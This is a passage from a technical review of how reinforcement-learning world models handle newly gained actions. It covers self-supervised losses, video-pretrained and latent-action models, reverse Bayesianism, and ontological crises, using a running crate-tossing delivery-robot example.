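where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and $\tau$ is a constant, 0.1 in these experiments. The model needs to keep only what distinguishes the candidates. If every crate has a distinctive label, the label may be enough, and the model can lose the contents.

The self-predictive loss measures only how far the predicted vector is from the vector of the real later observation, without comparing the prediction with alternative candidates. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would therefore get a perfect score while retaining no information about the images. To avoid this, such methods usually compute the target vectors with a separate copy of the network that changes more slowly. The loss also favours features the model can predict, so it may drop unpredictable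 ones.

While the delivery robot can only push, a crate's contents never change, so they are easy to predict. If they are visible, the reconstruction loss penalizes a model that leaves them out. The contrastive and self-predictive losses allow the model to keep them but don't always require it. A value loss does not reward the model for keeping them. No loss can make the model learn the contents if the crate is closed and nothing in the image is related to them.

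### MuZero with added self-supervision

Anand and colleagues used two benchmarks, Procgen and Meta-World. Procgen is a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. Scores are scaled so that 1 is the maximum. Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Agents train on 10 tasks in the ML-10 version and 45 in ML-45, then attempt different ones. The table gives scores for Procgen and success rates for Meta-World.

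| Test | MuZero alone | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With self-predictive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen, unseen levels | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| ML-10, training tasks | 97.6% | 97.8% | 78.1% | 82.5% |
| ML-10, unseen tasks | 26.5% | 25.0% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| ML-10, unseen tasks after more training | 94.1% | 97.5% | 60.0% | 51.3% |
| ML-45, training tasks | 77.2% | 74.9% | 57.5% | 54.4% |
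| ML-45, unseen tasks | 17.7% | 18.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| ML-45, unseen tasks after more training | 76.7% | 81.7% | 77.3% | 77.2% |

All three losses improved the average on Procgen, and the contrastive version matched MuZero's final score with a third of the data. The effect varied greatly between games. In Chaser, the contrastive and self-predictive losses both raised the score from 0.24 to 0.89, but in Dodgeball they lowered it from 0.77 to 0.29 and 0.41. Each method had only three to five runs.

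Anand and colleagues trained a decoder to draw the game from MuZero's internal state, without letting the decoder influence that state, to find out what the models had retained. In Chaser, MuZero's state contained the character's exact position at the current step but not at later predicted steps, while a model trained with the reconstruction loss could still predict the position several steps ahead. A value-trained model of the crates might also encode a fact at the current step and lose it in later predictions.

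Anand and colleagues found this surprising, because a value-equivalent model should keep whatever the task requires. They suggest that, in complex environments, rewards alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the task-relevant dynamics. But more accurate predictions didn't always improve play. The reconstruction loss raised the score from 0.42 to 0.76 in Climber but left it at 0.24 in Chaser, the only other game they examined this way.

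Self-supervision gave no clear benefit on Meta-World's unseen tasks. The results with and without reconstruction were too close to separate with two or three runs each. The contrastive and self-predictive versions did worse, but they also did worse on most of the training tasks, so the cause may be poorer learning in general rather than poorer transfer. After more training on the new tasks, reconstruction finished slightly ahead, though it had no advantage across that training period as a whole.

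Anand and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the weak transfer:

- The agent collected its data while pursuing the training tasks, so the model may be inaccurate elsewhere.
- Rewards and values still shaped the model, which may have given too much weight to features that mattered in the training tasks.
- The agent had to discover what the new task rewarded, and a good model of the dynamics doesn't supply this.
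- The agent could see only its last 15 observations, which may be too few to work out what the task is.

Procgen changes the environment and Meta-World changes the rewards, but both hold the action set fixed, so neither measures how well a model handles a new action. If an agent gained an action and kept its old task, it would not have to discover a new reward function, but it would still have biased data and a model shaped by its old rewards.

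*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, an agent that learns a broad model and trains its policy on imagined experience. The researchers stopped the reconstruction loss from shaping the model's internal states in one test, and the reward and value losses in another. They concluded that Dreamer depends mainly on the reconstruction loss, which is unsupervised. This is evidence about how Dreamer learns a given task, but it doesn't show whether the model can be reused for another.

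### Adding actions to a model trained on video

Self-supervised losses don't need rewards, so a model can learn from video of people and other machines before it has any actions of its own. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on over a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained the network with a self-predictive loss to predict the features of those parts.

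They then froze the image encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The predictor takes an encoded image, the gripper's state and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next image. An action is seven numbers describing the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The robot uses decision-time planning with a photograph of the goal instead of rewards, and looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the photograph.

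Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns to imitate recorded robot behaviour. The table gives average success rates from ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
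| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

(For the last two tasks, the robot also received photographs of two intermediate stages.)

These results are more relevant to the central argument than the MuZero experiments are. The encoder was trained without any actions and did not change afterwards, so it must already have kept enough detail for the arm's actions, and in this case only a predictor for the new actions had to be added.

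However, the training videos included people handling objects, so the encoder had seen many similar actions. The comparison with Octo also doesn't isolate the benefit of video, because Octo imitates instead of planning and had itself been trained on more than a million robot trajectories. The planner considered only movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in the robot data. The researchers also had to find a suitable camera position by trial and error, since the model couldn't reliably infer the direction of a movement when the robot's base was out of view.

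Assran and colleagues chose to predict features because a model that predicts pixels has to model unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. In one laboratory, they also tested Cosmos, a video-generation model, after training it further on robot data. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never succeeded at picking up and placing an object. This is strong evidence that planning with generated video is slow, but weaker evidence about what Cosmos had learned, because its planner compared only a tenth as many candidates in each round.

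Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Critiques of World Models* that a world model should simulate every possibility on which an agent could act. They favour a loss that compares generated predictions with real observations. If the aim is to simulate every such possibility, designers can't dismiss the position of each leaf as irrelevant in advance, because a robot that learns to pick leaves will need it.

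*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) measured how much action-labelled video a broad model needs. Its model, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. Some versions received the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only part of that time and a placeholder for the rest. The researchers compared the predicted videos with real ones on two measures of image similarity. They scaled each measure so that a model given no actions scored 0% and a model given all of them scored 100%. Ten hours of actions gave scores of 53% and 75%, and 100 hours gave 85% and 100%.

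In another test, the model received actions only for the Overworld, the main region of the game, and only unlabelled video for two other regions, the Nether and the End. It scored 76% in the Nether and 80% in the End. It needed that video, since a model trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions for the Nether.

These scores measure prediction rather than control. The version that Hafner and colleagues used for control had all the action labels. After training in games simulated by its own model, the agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 real games, each an hour long. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds using only recorded data. In the simulated games, items in the player's inventory were still sometimes unclear or changed over time. These items take up little of the screen, but they determine what the player can build.

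The mouse and keyboard worked the same way in every region, and the unlabelled videos showed players using them. The model therefore had examples of the actions' effects but lacked labels for the actions. The equivalent in robotics would be a robot that learns to toss after its model was trained on recordings of many other robots tossing. Predicting the effects of an action that nobody has recorded is harder.

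### Actions inferred from video

A model can also learn from unlabelled video by inferring the actions itself. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AdaWorld*, trained an encoder to compress the change between two successive frames, $f_t$ and $f_{t+1}$, into a short code $\tilde a$, known as a latent action. A decoder then has to predict the second frame from the first frame and the code. Training maximizes

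$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(f_{t+1} \mid \tilde a, f_t)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(\tilde a \mid f_t, f_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\tilde a)\right).$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the amount of information in the code. If $\beta$ is too high, the code can't represent the variety of changes in the videos, and if it is too low, the code includes details of the particular scene.

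Gao and colleagues then trained a separate world model to predict video from latent actions, using about two billion frames from games, robots and people. To give this model a new set of controls, they recorded a few examples of each control and used the encoder to find the corresponding latent actions. For a short list of controls, such as game buttons, they averaged the latent actions for each control. For continuous controls, they trained a small network to translate commands into latent actions. They then trained the whole model a little further.

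The paper describes this as efficient even with about 50 interactions, and reports better planning than with a model trained on video without latent actions. In a human evaluation of robot videos, its model scored 70.5% at copying actions from one scene to another, while three alternatives scored 3.5% or less.

Work from 2026 extends the method and finds weaknesses in it. Jiang and Gu (2026), in *Olaf-World*, report that latent actions often fail to transfer between scenes because they mix the action with details of the scene. They therefore train latent actions to match changes in the features of a frozen video encoder, and can then adapt the model to new controls with as little as one minute of labelled data. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses only everyday video, whose clips share no common body or set of controls. A small controller translates robot commands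 into latent actions, and planning for manipulation and navigation then works almost as well as with models trained on action-labelled data from those tasks.

Several projects use latent actions to combine data from different bodies. *DreamDojo* (2026) pretrains a robot's world model on videos of people, using latent actions in place of the missing action labels. *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) trains a model on 23 datasets, with about 550 million frames of robots and people, and then adapts it to particular robots. Its video predictions improved on two real robots, but the evidence that it follows different commands from the same starting image consists only of examples. *OneLA* (2026) uses one set of latent actions for games, driving, navigation and robots, and trains small networks on labelled data to connect each system's own controls to that set.

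A latent action summarizes what changed, and the agent may have caused only part of the change. For example, one of the "actions" that *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* copies from one video to another is a person walking into view, which the delivery robot can't choose to make happen.

This could cause trouble with tossing if the first frame doesn't show what is in a crate. The second frame would still show any broken glass, so the encoder can put the breakage into the code. The model would then treat "toss and break" and "toss and land safely" as different actions. The robot has only one toss command, and averaging the codes for its recorded tosses would blend the two results, much as the merged model averaged their rewards. If the first frame does show the contents, the penalty on the code helps the robot, because the decoder can predict the breakage from the image and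 the code doesn't have to include it. *OneLA* also trains its world model to predict the code of the change that actually occurs.

### Decision-focused models for many bodies

Decision-focused models can also learn to control many kinds of body. The best-known example is TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023. It learns to predict rewards, values and its own next internal state without reconstructing observations. One model with 317 million parameters learned 80 simulated tasks with several kinds of body and different sets of actions. The same researchers' *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) increased the number of tasks to 200 and added language instructions.

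TD-MPC2 isn't purely decision-focused, because it is also trained to predict its own next internal state, which is a self-predictive loss. MuZero with the losses added by Anand and colleagues also mixes the two approaches. But TD-MPC2 learns only from data with recorded actions and rewards, so it can't use ordinary video.

A decision-focused model trained on many robot bodies tends to retain more information, because it has to represent whatever affects any of those robots' decisions. If one robot in the training set already tosses crates, a shared model has to record what the crates contain, which helps a second robot that learns to toss later.

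TD-MPC2 handles different bodies by zero-padding every action vector to a common length. A designer could assign a new gripper to an unused dimension, but the model would have no data on what that dimension does on this robot, and it may have controlled something different on another body. Latent actions reduce this problem because they describe an action by the visible change it causes. However, they require that change to be visible, whereas TD-MPC2 can also learn about actions whose effects appear only in the rewards.

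In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cover both broad and decision-focused models and judge a model by the quality of the decisions it supports. This standard is sensible for the actions an agent already has, but a broad model gets no credit under it for keeping facts that only a later action will use, unless the test includes later actions.

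### The cost of extra detail

A broad model can waste capacity on detail that no decision needs, such as the crates' labels in the earlier example. Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters and took at least 256 specialized processors to train for a single game. Planning also takes more compute when the model has to generate images. For a fixed task, a small decision-focused model is often the better choice. Adding self-supervision can also make an agent worse at its task, as it did on Dodgeball.

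Blackwell's theorem implies that discarding any distinction can make some future decision worse. A broad model is more likely to have kept the distinction a new action needs, but the agent must still find it. For example, V-JEPA 2's encoder describes each image with $16 \times 16 \times 1{,}408$, or about 360,000, numbers, without indicating which ones matter for a new action such as tossing an object.

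This search may not take long. Suppose a broad model records 1,000 independent yes-or-no features of every crate, including whether it holds glass, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. After five tosses, about 31 of the other features will match the pattern of breakages by chance. After ten tosses about one will, and after twenty there will almost certainly be none. Doubling the number of features adds only one toss. The calculation is optimistic, because a real network may spread one fact over many numbers, and the right rule may combine several facts.

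### What passive video leaves out

Even a model that keeps every visible detail may not predict what a new action does. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that, before training on robot data, their model's predictions do not directly take into account the causal effect of an agent's actions. People in videos also choose their actions for reasons. Suppose half of the crates in a warehouse hold glass and the rest are empty, and a model is trained on videos of workers who toss only the crates they know to be empty, so no tossed crate breaks. If the crates are closed, the model will learn that tossing is safe, but half of the crates will break when a robot tosses them at random. If the contents are visible, the model can tell the two kinds of crate apart, but the videos still contain no example of a crate of glass being tossed.

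Selecting good examples can cause a similar error. Hafner and colleagues used clips of players completing tasks to teach Dreamer 4 what to do, but left those clips out when training it to predict the game so that its predictions wouldn't be too optimistic.

A self-supervised loss does not make a model broad if its data is narrow. The taxi-route models were self-supervised too, and those trained on shortest paths failed after a few detours. Anand and colleagues found the same dependence on data in Procgen. With only ten training levels per game, the self-supervised losses raised MuZero's score on new levels from 0.07 to between 0.09 and 0.13. With unlimited levels, they raised it from 0.68 to between 0.80 and 0.93. Similarly, even a million hours of video of the delivery robot's own pushing would contain no crate in the air, whichever loss the designer used.

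## Revising a model when new actions are discovered

No training method can prepare a model for every action, so an agent that gains a new action may have to revise its model. Economists and philosophers study a closely related problem, which they call growing awareness, of how people should change their beliefs when they discover a possibility they had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't solve this problem, because it uses evidence to rule out possibilities but can't add new ones or raise a probability that started at zero.

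### States as lists of outcomes

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010; final version 2013) builds states from the acts a person knows about and the consequences those acts could have, because a person whose awareness is still growing doesn't have a complete list of states. Each state specifies the consequence of every act, so with $|F|$ acts and $|C|$ consequences there are $|C|^{|F|}$ conceivable states.

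A state here describes what would happen under each act the agent might choose, unlike a state in a Markov decision process, which describes the agent's present situation.

Suppose a rougher version of the delivery robot can push or drag crates, and either act may break the contents. With the consequences "intact" and "broken", there are four states: both acts leave the contents intact, only pushing does, only dragging does, or neither does. When the robot learns to toss crates, each of these states splits in two, according to whether a toss would break the contents, giving $2^3 = 8$ states.

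A new consequence adds states without splitting the old ones. With two acts, going from two consequences to three keeps the four old states and adds five. Karni and Vierø also consider new links between known acts and known consequences. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, for example, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but didn't suspect that the bowls could help spread it. Discovering such a link adds no conceivable states, but it gives some existing ones a positive probability for the first time.

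A new capability can involve more than one of these discoveries at once. The original delivery robot could only push crates and had only seen them arrive intact, so its model had one state. Tossing adds a new act and a new consequence, broken glass. With two acts and two possible consequences for each, the model now has four states. Karni and Vierø handle such cases by applying their results for each kind of discovery.

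In this framework, the state description is never too coarse for a known act. Crates that would survive a toss and crates that wouldn't are in different states as soon as the robot knows that tossing is possible, even if it knows nothing about glass. But the new states only distinguish crates by the possible results of a toss. The robot still has to learn which crates are in which state, for example by learning that a glint in the camera image is a sign of glass.

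### Keeping old beliefs in proportion

Karni and Vierø's rule for revising beliefs, reverse Bayesianism, is that old events keep their relative probabilities. Let $P$ be the person's beliefs before discovering a new act and $P^+$ the beliefs afterwards, and let $E(s)$ be the group of new states into which an old state $s$ splits. Then for any two old states $s$ and $s'$ that the person thought possible,

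$$\frac{P(s)}{P(s')} = \frac{P^+(E(s))}{P^+(E(s'))}.$$

After a new act is discovered, the groups $E(s)$ still cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to one. Keeping the ratios therefore gives each group the same probability as the old state it came from. A new consequence adds states outside these groups, so the old states must lose some probability. If the new states together have a probability of 10%, every old state loses a tenth of its probability. A person who later ruled out the new states by ordinary Bayesian updating would return to the original beliefs, which explains the rule's name.

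Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. They assume the person maximizes expected utility at every stage, and that a discovery doesn't change how the person ranks gambles over known consequences. They also assume the person ranks bets on old states the same way after those states split. They prove that a person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when utilities for known consequences stay the same and probabilities follow the rule.

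### How to divide each old state

Suppose pushing would break the contents of 10% of crates and dragging would break 20%, independently of each other. The third column of the table gives the probabilities of the four old states. The last two columns show one way to divide those probabilities when the robot learns to toss.

| Push | Drag | Old probability | Toss leaves contents intact | Toss breaks contents |
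|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 72% | 54% | 18% |
| Intact | Broken | 18% | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| Broken | Intact | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| Broken | Broken | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Reverse Bayesianism requires the last two figures in each row to add up to the old probability, but allows any split between them. The total chance that a toss breaks something could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the reward is 12 when nothing breaks and −20 when something does, the average reward for tossing could be anywhere from −20 to 12, so the rule doesn't help the robot decide whether to toss.

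Karni and Vierø accept that their theory doesn't predict the probabilities of new events. They don't consider this a serious limitation, because ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's initial probabilities either, and in both theories the probabilities can be inferred from the person's choices. This is a fair defence of the rule as a standard of consistency, but it is less useful to a designer, who has to give the robot some basis for making those choices.

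The table's division follows an extra assumption from Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, which is that the results of different acts are statistically independent. If the robot also knows that a toss breaks the contents of a share $\delta$ of all crates, it can divide every old state in the same proportion:

$$P^+(s \text{ and a toss breaks the contents}) = \delta\, P(s).$$

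In the table, $\delta = 0.25$. The robot still has to learn this number, perhaps by tossing some crates, but it needs only one number instead of four.

Chakravarty and colleagues acknowledge that whether the outcomes of different acts are independent depends on the acts. Whether fracking contaminates groundwater probably has nothing to do with whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. But a person's risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. Crates are like the second case, because their contents affect what happens under every act.

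If the acts are not independent, the robot also needs to know the correlation $\rho$ between a toss breaking the contents and the crate being in old state $s$:

$$P^+(s \text{ and a toss breaks the contents}) = \delta P(s) + \rho \sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)\,P(s)\,(1-P(s))}.$$

The second row of the table covers crates whose contents would break if dragged but not if pushed. If a toss would also break the contents of all these crates, the correlation is about 0.81, and the figure in the last column rises from 4.5% to 18%. A robot that assumed independence would expect a toss to break the contents of only a quarter of them. This assumption simplifies the calculation by treating experience with old actions as irrelevant to which crates are safe for the new one.

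### Objections to the rule

The rule may also be wrong about the old events. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) argues that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality. In the paper's example, someone doesn't know which film a cinema is showing and thinks it twice as likely to be in German as in French. The person then realises that films also differ in how difficult their language is. The rule requires German to remain twice as likely as French, which Steele and Stefánsson agree seems reasonable at first.

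But suppose the person recalls that the cinema's customers are mostly beginners, and that German films tend to use harder language. It would then be sensible to think German less likely than before. The person already had this evidence about the cinema but couldn't see its relevance without the idea of language difficulty. This makes it hard for a defender of the rule to say that discovering the possibility and using the evidence were separate steps. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that growing awareness blurs the boundary between old and new beliefs, so there is no general way to say which beliefs it should leave unchanged.

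Similarly, a new action could change the delivery robot's beliefs about an old one. When the robot discovers that tossing a crate can break its contents, it may realise that pushing a crate off a kerb could do so too.

Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to "basic" propositions, which contain no words such as "not" or "or". If the rule also applied to a proposition and its negation, it would fix the ratio of their probabilities. Since those probabilities add up to one, neither could ever change, and no probability would be left for a newly discovered third language. The restriction makes the rule depend on which propositions the person treats as basic, but Steele and Stefánsson regard that as a legitimate part of describing what the person is aware of.

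Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the problem into two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their old beliefs to the new set. In his view, Mahtani's 2021 counterexamples show that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can define a rule for the second. This order is also right for a world model, because an agent can't work out the probability that a toss will break glass until its model can represent glass.

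The objections are weaker for Karni and Vierø's own model than for the rule in general. Steele and Stefánsson grant that the arguments for the rule are arguably sound within the restricted models its defenders use. Economists have also relaxed some of these restrictions. For example, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow the discovery of a new consequence to rule out states that the person previously thought possible.

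Evidence about how people behave is limited. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Becker and others whose results are consistent with the rule. They also cite a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who showed in 2018 that for a new consequence the model makes no unique prediction about people's choices among the acts available to them. An experiment can therefore find behaviour consistent with the rule without strongly supporting it.

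### Searching for unknown actions

Karni and Vierø describe how beliefs change after a discovery, but not how an agent could search for new actions. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) gives the agent a special "explore" action that may reveal an action it didn't know it had. The agent must decide how long to keep exploring when there may be nothing left to find.

Suppose one useful action is still unknown, and let $D(t)$ be the chance that the $t$-th attempt reveals it if all earlier attempts have failed. The chance that it is still unknown after $T$ attempts is

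$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \left(1 - D(t)\right).$$

If no single attempt is certain to succeed, this product shrinks to zero exactly when the sum $D(1) + D(2) + \dots$ is infinite. Halpern, Rong and Saxena proved that an agent can learn to act near-optimally under exactly the same condition. If the sum is finite, there is some chance that the agent will never find the action.

For example, if $D(t) = 1/(t+1)$, the chance that the agent still hasn't found the action after $T$ attempts is $1/(T+1)$, or 1% after 99 attempts. If $D(t) = 1/(t+1)^2$, that chance never falls below one half. Discovery can be slow even when the sum of $D(t)$ is infinite. If $D(t) = 1/\left((t+1)\ln(t+1)\right)$, the agent eventually finds the action, but halving the chance that it hasn't yet done so requires roughly squaring the number of attempts. For the agent to learn in polynomial time, the sum has to grow at least as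 fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts.

An agent can also ask people for new actions. Chandak and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Mandel and others that tries to save human effort by asking only in the states where a new action is most likely to improve performance.

If an agent's state description is too coarse to predict what a new action does, discovering the action doesn't fix that. The guarantee of near-optimal behaviour assumes that the agent can distinguish between states in which its actions have different results.

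### Discovering variables along with actions

Innes and Lascarides removed this assumption in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019). Their agent describes the world with a list of variables, and it may start out unaware of some variables and actions that are essential to success. It learns from its own experience and from an expert, who sometimes points out a better action than the one the agent chose.

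The expert's advice can reveal that the model is missing a variable. Suppose the expert tells the delivery robot that it should have tossed one crate and pushed another, but the robot describes both crates identically. No policy based on that description could follow both pieces of advice, so the robot can infer that the crates differ in a way it doesn't represent. It then asks the expert how they differ and adds "contents" to its variables.

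Innes and Lascarides proved that their agent converges to near-optimal behaviour, and their experiments showed that it learned faster when it kept its existing knowledge after each discovery than when it discarded that knowledge. Their method is the most direct answer to the problem of merged states, because the agent revises its description of the world as well as its list of actions. However, it relies on an expert who can name the missing variable. A robot without such an expert has to find the difference between the merged states in its own data.

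### Algorithms for growing action sets

Most algorithms for new actions leave the state description alone. Chandak and colleagues use their assumption that nearby actions have similar effects to limit how much an agent can lose by lacking some actions. Let $v^*$ be the value of the best policy with every possible action, and $v^*_k$ the value of the best policy with the actions available after $k$ additions. At the starting state $s_0$,

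$$v^*(s_0) - v^*_k(s_0) \le \frac{\gamma \rho\, \epsilon_k}{(1-\gamma)^2} R_{\max}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits how quickly effects change across the hidden space of actions, and $\epsilon_k$ has to be the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. The paper defines $\epsilon_k$ using only the available actions, but the bound would then fail if these were all close together and the best action was far away. If new actions keep arriving from every part of the space, $\epsilon_k$ shrinks to zero and each addition eventually makes little difference.

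The bound is loose for agents that look far ahead. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, any two policies differ in value by at most 200. The bound is below 200 only if $\rho\,\epsilon_k$ is below about 0.02. This requires every possible action to have an almost identical substitute among the available ones, and a robot that can only push has no such substitute for tossing.

Chandak and colleagues' algorithm, LAICA, splits the policy into two parts. The first chooses a point in an estimated action space, and the second converts that point into one of the available actions. The algorithm learns the space by learning to identify which action led from one state to the next. This doesn't require rewards, so it usually takes less data than learning a policy. When new actions arrive, only the second part needs new parameters. The algorithm retrains that part, then uses rewards to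 improve the first.

The researchers tested LAICA on a maze with 256 possible movements and on two simulated recommender systems, one with 1,498 video tutorials and one with 1,843 software tools. They built the recommender simulations from records of real users' clicks. In each test, the agent started with a fifth of the actions and received the rest in four batches. They compared LAICA with an agent that relearned from scratch after each new batch and one that added parameters for the new actions. The better version of LAICA performed almost twice as well as either.

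However, LAICA was already ahead before the first new batch arrived, so part of its advantage came from a better representation of actions rather than from adapting to new ones. The tests also didn't include cases where the state lacks a distinction needed to predict a new action's effects. In the maze, the state is the agent's position, which is enough to predict the effect of a new movement. The recommender systems describe recent items by their features, so a new tutorial can be described using the existing features.

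*Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jain and others, presents a method for using new actions without retraining. The method first learns to represent each action from information collected separately from the task, such as observations of a tool in use. It then trains a policy that can choose among whatever actions it is given. The representations supply some of the missing evidence about a new action, but the policy still has to select the action only when it is appropriate. Observations of how a tossed crate moves don't help a robot decide whether to toss one if its description of the warehouse omits what crates contain.

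New actions can also slow learning, because the agent has to spend time trying them. *Action Pick-up in Dynamic Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that selects the most promising new actions before training. It combines pairs of actions from the agent's best old policy into "ideal" actions, then keeps the new actions most similar to these. For example, if the best route through a grid often goes up and right, an ideal action might be a diagonal step. The method made learning more efficient in tests on two simulated environments.

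Choosing by similarity favours improvements on what the agent already does. The method could reject tossing because it is unlike any combination of pushes, even if tossing would be the most valuable addition. Ye and colleagues point out that new actions can lead to new states, but they keep the set of states fixed to simplify the model.

Pan and colleagues' 2025 method, described earlier, also keeps the set of states fixed. All these methods can succeed if the state description already includes whatever the new action depends on.

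### Adapting after a sudden change

Research on sudden environmental change offers some ideas for revising the model itself. In the doctoral thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained agents in small grid worlds and then changed the rules without signaling the change to them. In one test, a door that had opened with a yellow key now needed a blue one. In another, deadly lava became safe to walk on, which opened a shortcut. In a third, harmless lava became dangerous.

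Balloch's agent, WorldCloner, keeps a world model made of readable rules. Each rule has conditions, such as a range of positions for the agent, and a predicted result. If a rule's result occurs in a situation its conditions don't cover, WorldCloner can widen the conditions. If a transition contradicts a rule, WorldCloner splits the rule along one feature of the state and adds a new rule for the exception. It then uses the revised rules to simulate the changed world and retrain its policy.

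Splitting a rule is close to what the delivery robot needs. If the robot had a rule that tossed crates land safely, the first broken crate would contradict it, and the robot could split the rule according to the crate's contents. But it could do this only if the contents were among the features it already records.

Balloch compared WorldCloner with Dreamer, which learns a neural world model, and PPO, a common method that learns a policy without a world model.

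| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Lava becomes safe | WorldCloner adapted before PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut |
| Lava becomes dangerous | Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted at the same time, and PPO never fully recovered |

These results are averages of only three runs, so small differences in speed may not mean much. Dreamer's failure to find the shortcut is the result most relevant to new actions. When the key changed or the lava became dangerous, the old behaviour stopped working, so the agent could tell that something was wrong. When the lava became safe, the old route still worked, so the agent had no such sign of a change. An agent's old behaviour also still works when it gains a new action.

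How an agent explores therefore matters. When Balloch compared exploration methods on another version of the safe-lava test, only some found the shortcut. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the policy network's parameters, was one of the more successful methods in the key test and in a test that lengthened the thigh of a simulated walking robot. The thigh test resembles gaining a new effector in that it changed the effects of the robot's existing commands.

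Balloch also trained a world model to predict a list of named concepts, such as whether a mug is in a microwave. On recorded robot data, it identified concepts correctly 91.9% of the time on average. Such a model may keep distinctions that are unnecessary for the agent's current actions, but only those the designer listed.

### Models that revise themselves

In their 2026 survey, Chu and colleagues divide world modelling into three levels and treat revision as a distinct capability. A "predictor" predicts one step, a "simulator" combines predictions to compare longer plans, and an "evolver" collects evidence and changes the model. An agent should move to the third level when its predictions keep failing in ways that replanning with the same model can't fix. It should then test the revised model before relying on it.

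This describes what such systems should do, but it is not evidence that they can do it reliably. Chu and colleagues find partial examples in scientific discovery, automated experiments and agents that adapt as they work, but they list problems that researchers would have to solve before using the approach on a large scale.

A missing distinction may not produce any obvious failures, even though failed predictions are a sensible reason to revise a model. After many tosses, a model that merges the distinct cases and gives a 5% chance of breakage may still be right on average, so each broken crate looks like bad luck.

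## When the agent's values no longer apply to the revised model

After an agent adds a missing distinction to its model, it still has to decide what the newly distinguished outcomes are worth. Once the delivery robot's model separates intact glass from broken glass, the robot can predict that a toss will leave shards at the destination, but it can't determine from that prediction whether the shards count as a delivery.

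In earlier examples, this question didn't arise because the robot had a reward of −20 for breaking glass. Suppose instead that the owner wrote down the robot's values when it could only push. A delivered crate is worth 10, and a crate that arrives within a minute is worth 2 more. Pushing is too slow to earn the extra 2, but tossing isn't. The owner never mentioned breakages because pushing never caused any.

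### Ontological crises

An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects its model uses to describe the world. Designers often state an agent's goals in the same terms, so if the agent replaces its ontology, its original goal may not be well defined in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for this problem, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

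De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its utility function, which scores how good each state is, depends on temperature, and temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. People can have similar crises. *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild goals that were based on that faith.

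Neither example involves a new action. A discovery can cause a crisis while the action set stays the same, and many new actions cause no crisis. But a new action can lead an agent to revise its ontology, and it can produce outcomes that nobody considered when stating the goal.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function into the new ontology. His method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

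The method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If $U$ is the old utility function, the value of a new state $s$ is the average of the old values:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s)\, U(s_0)$$

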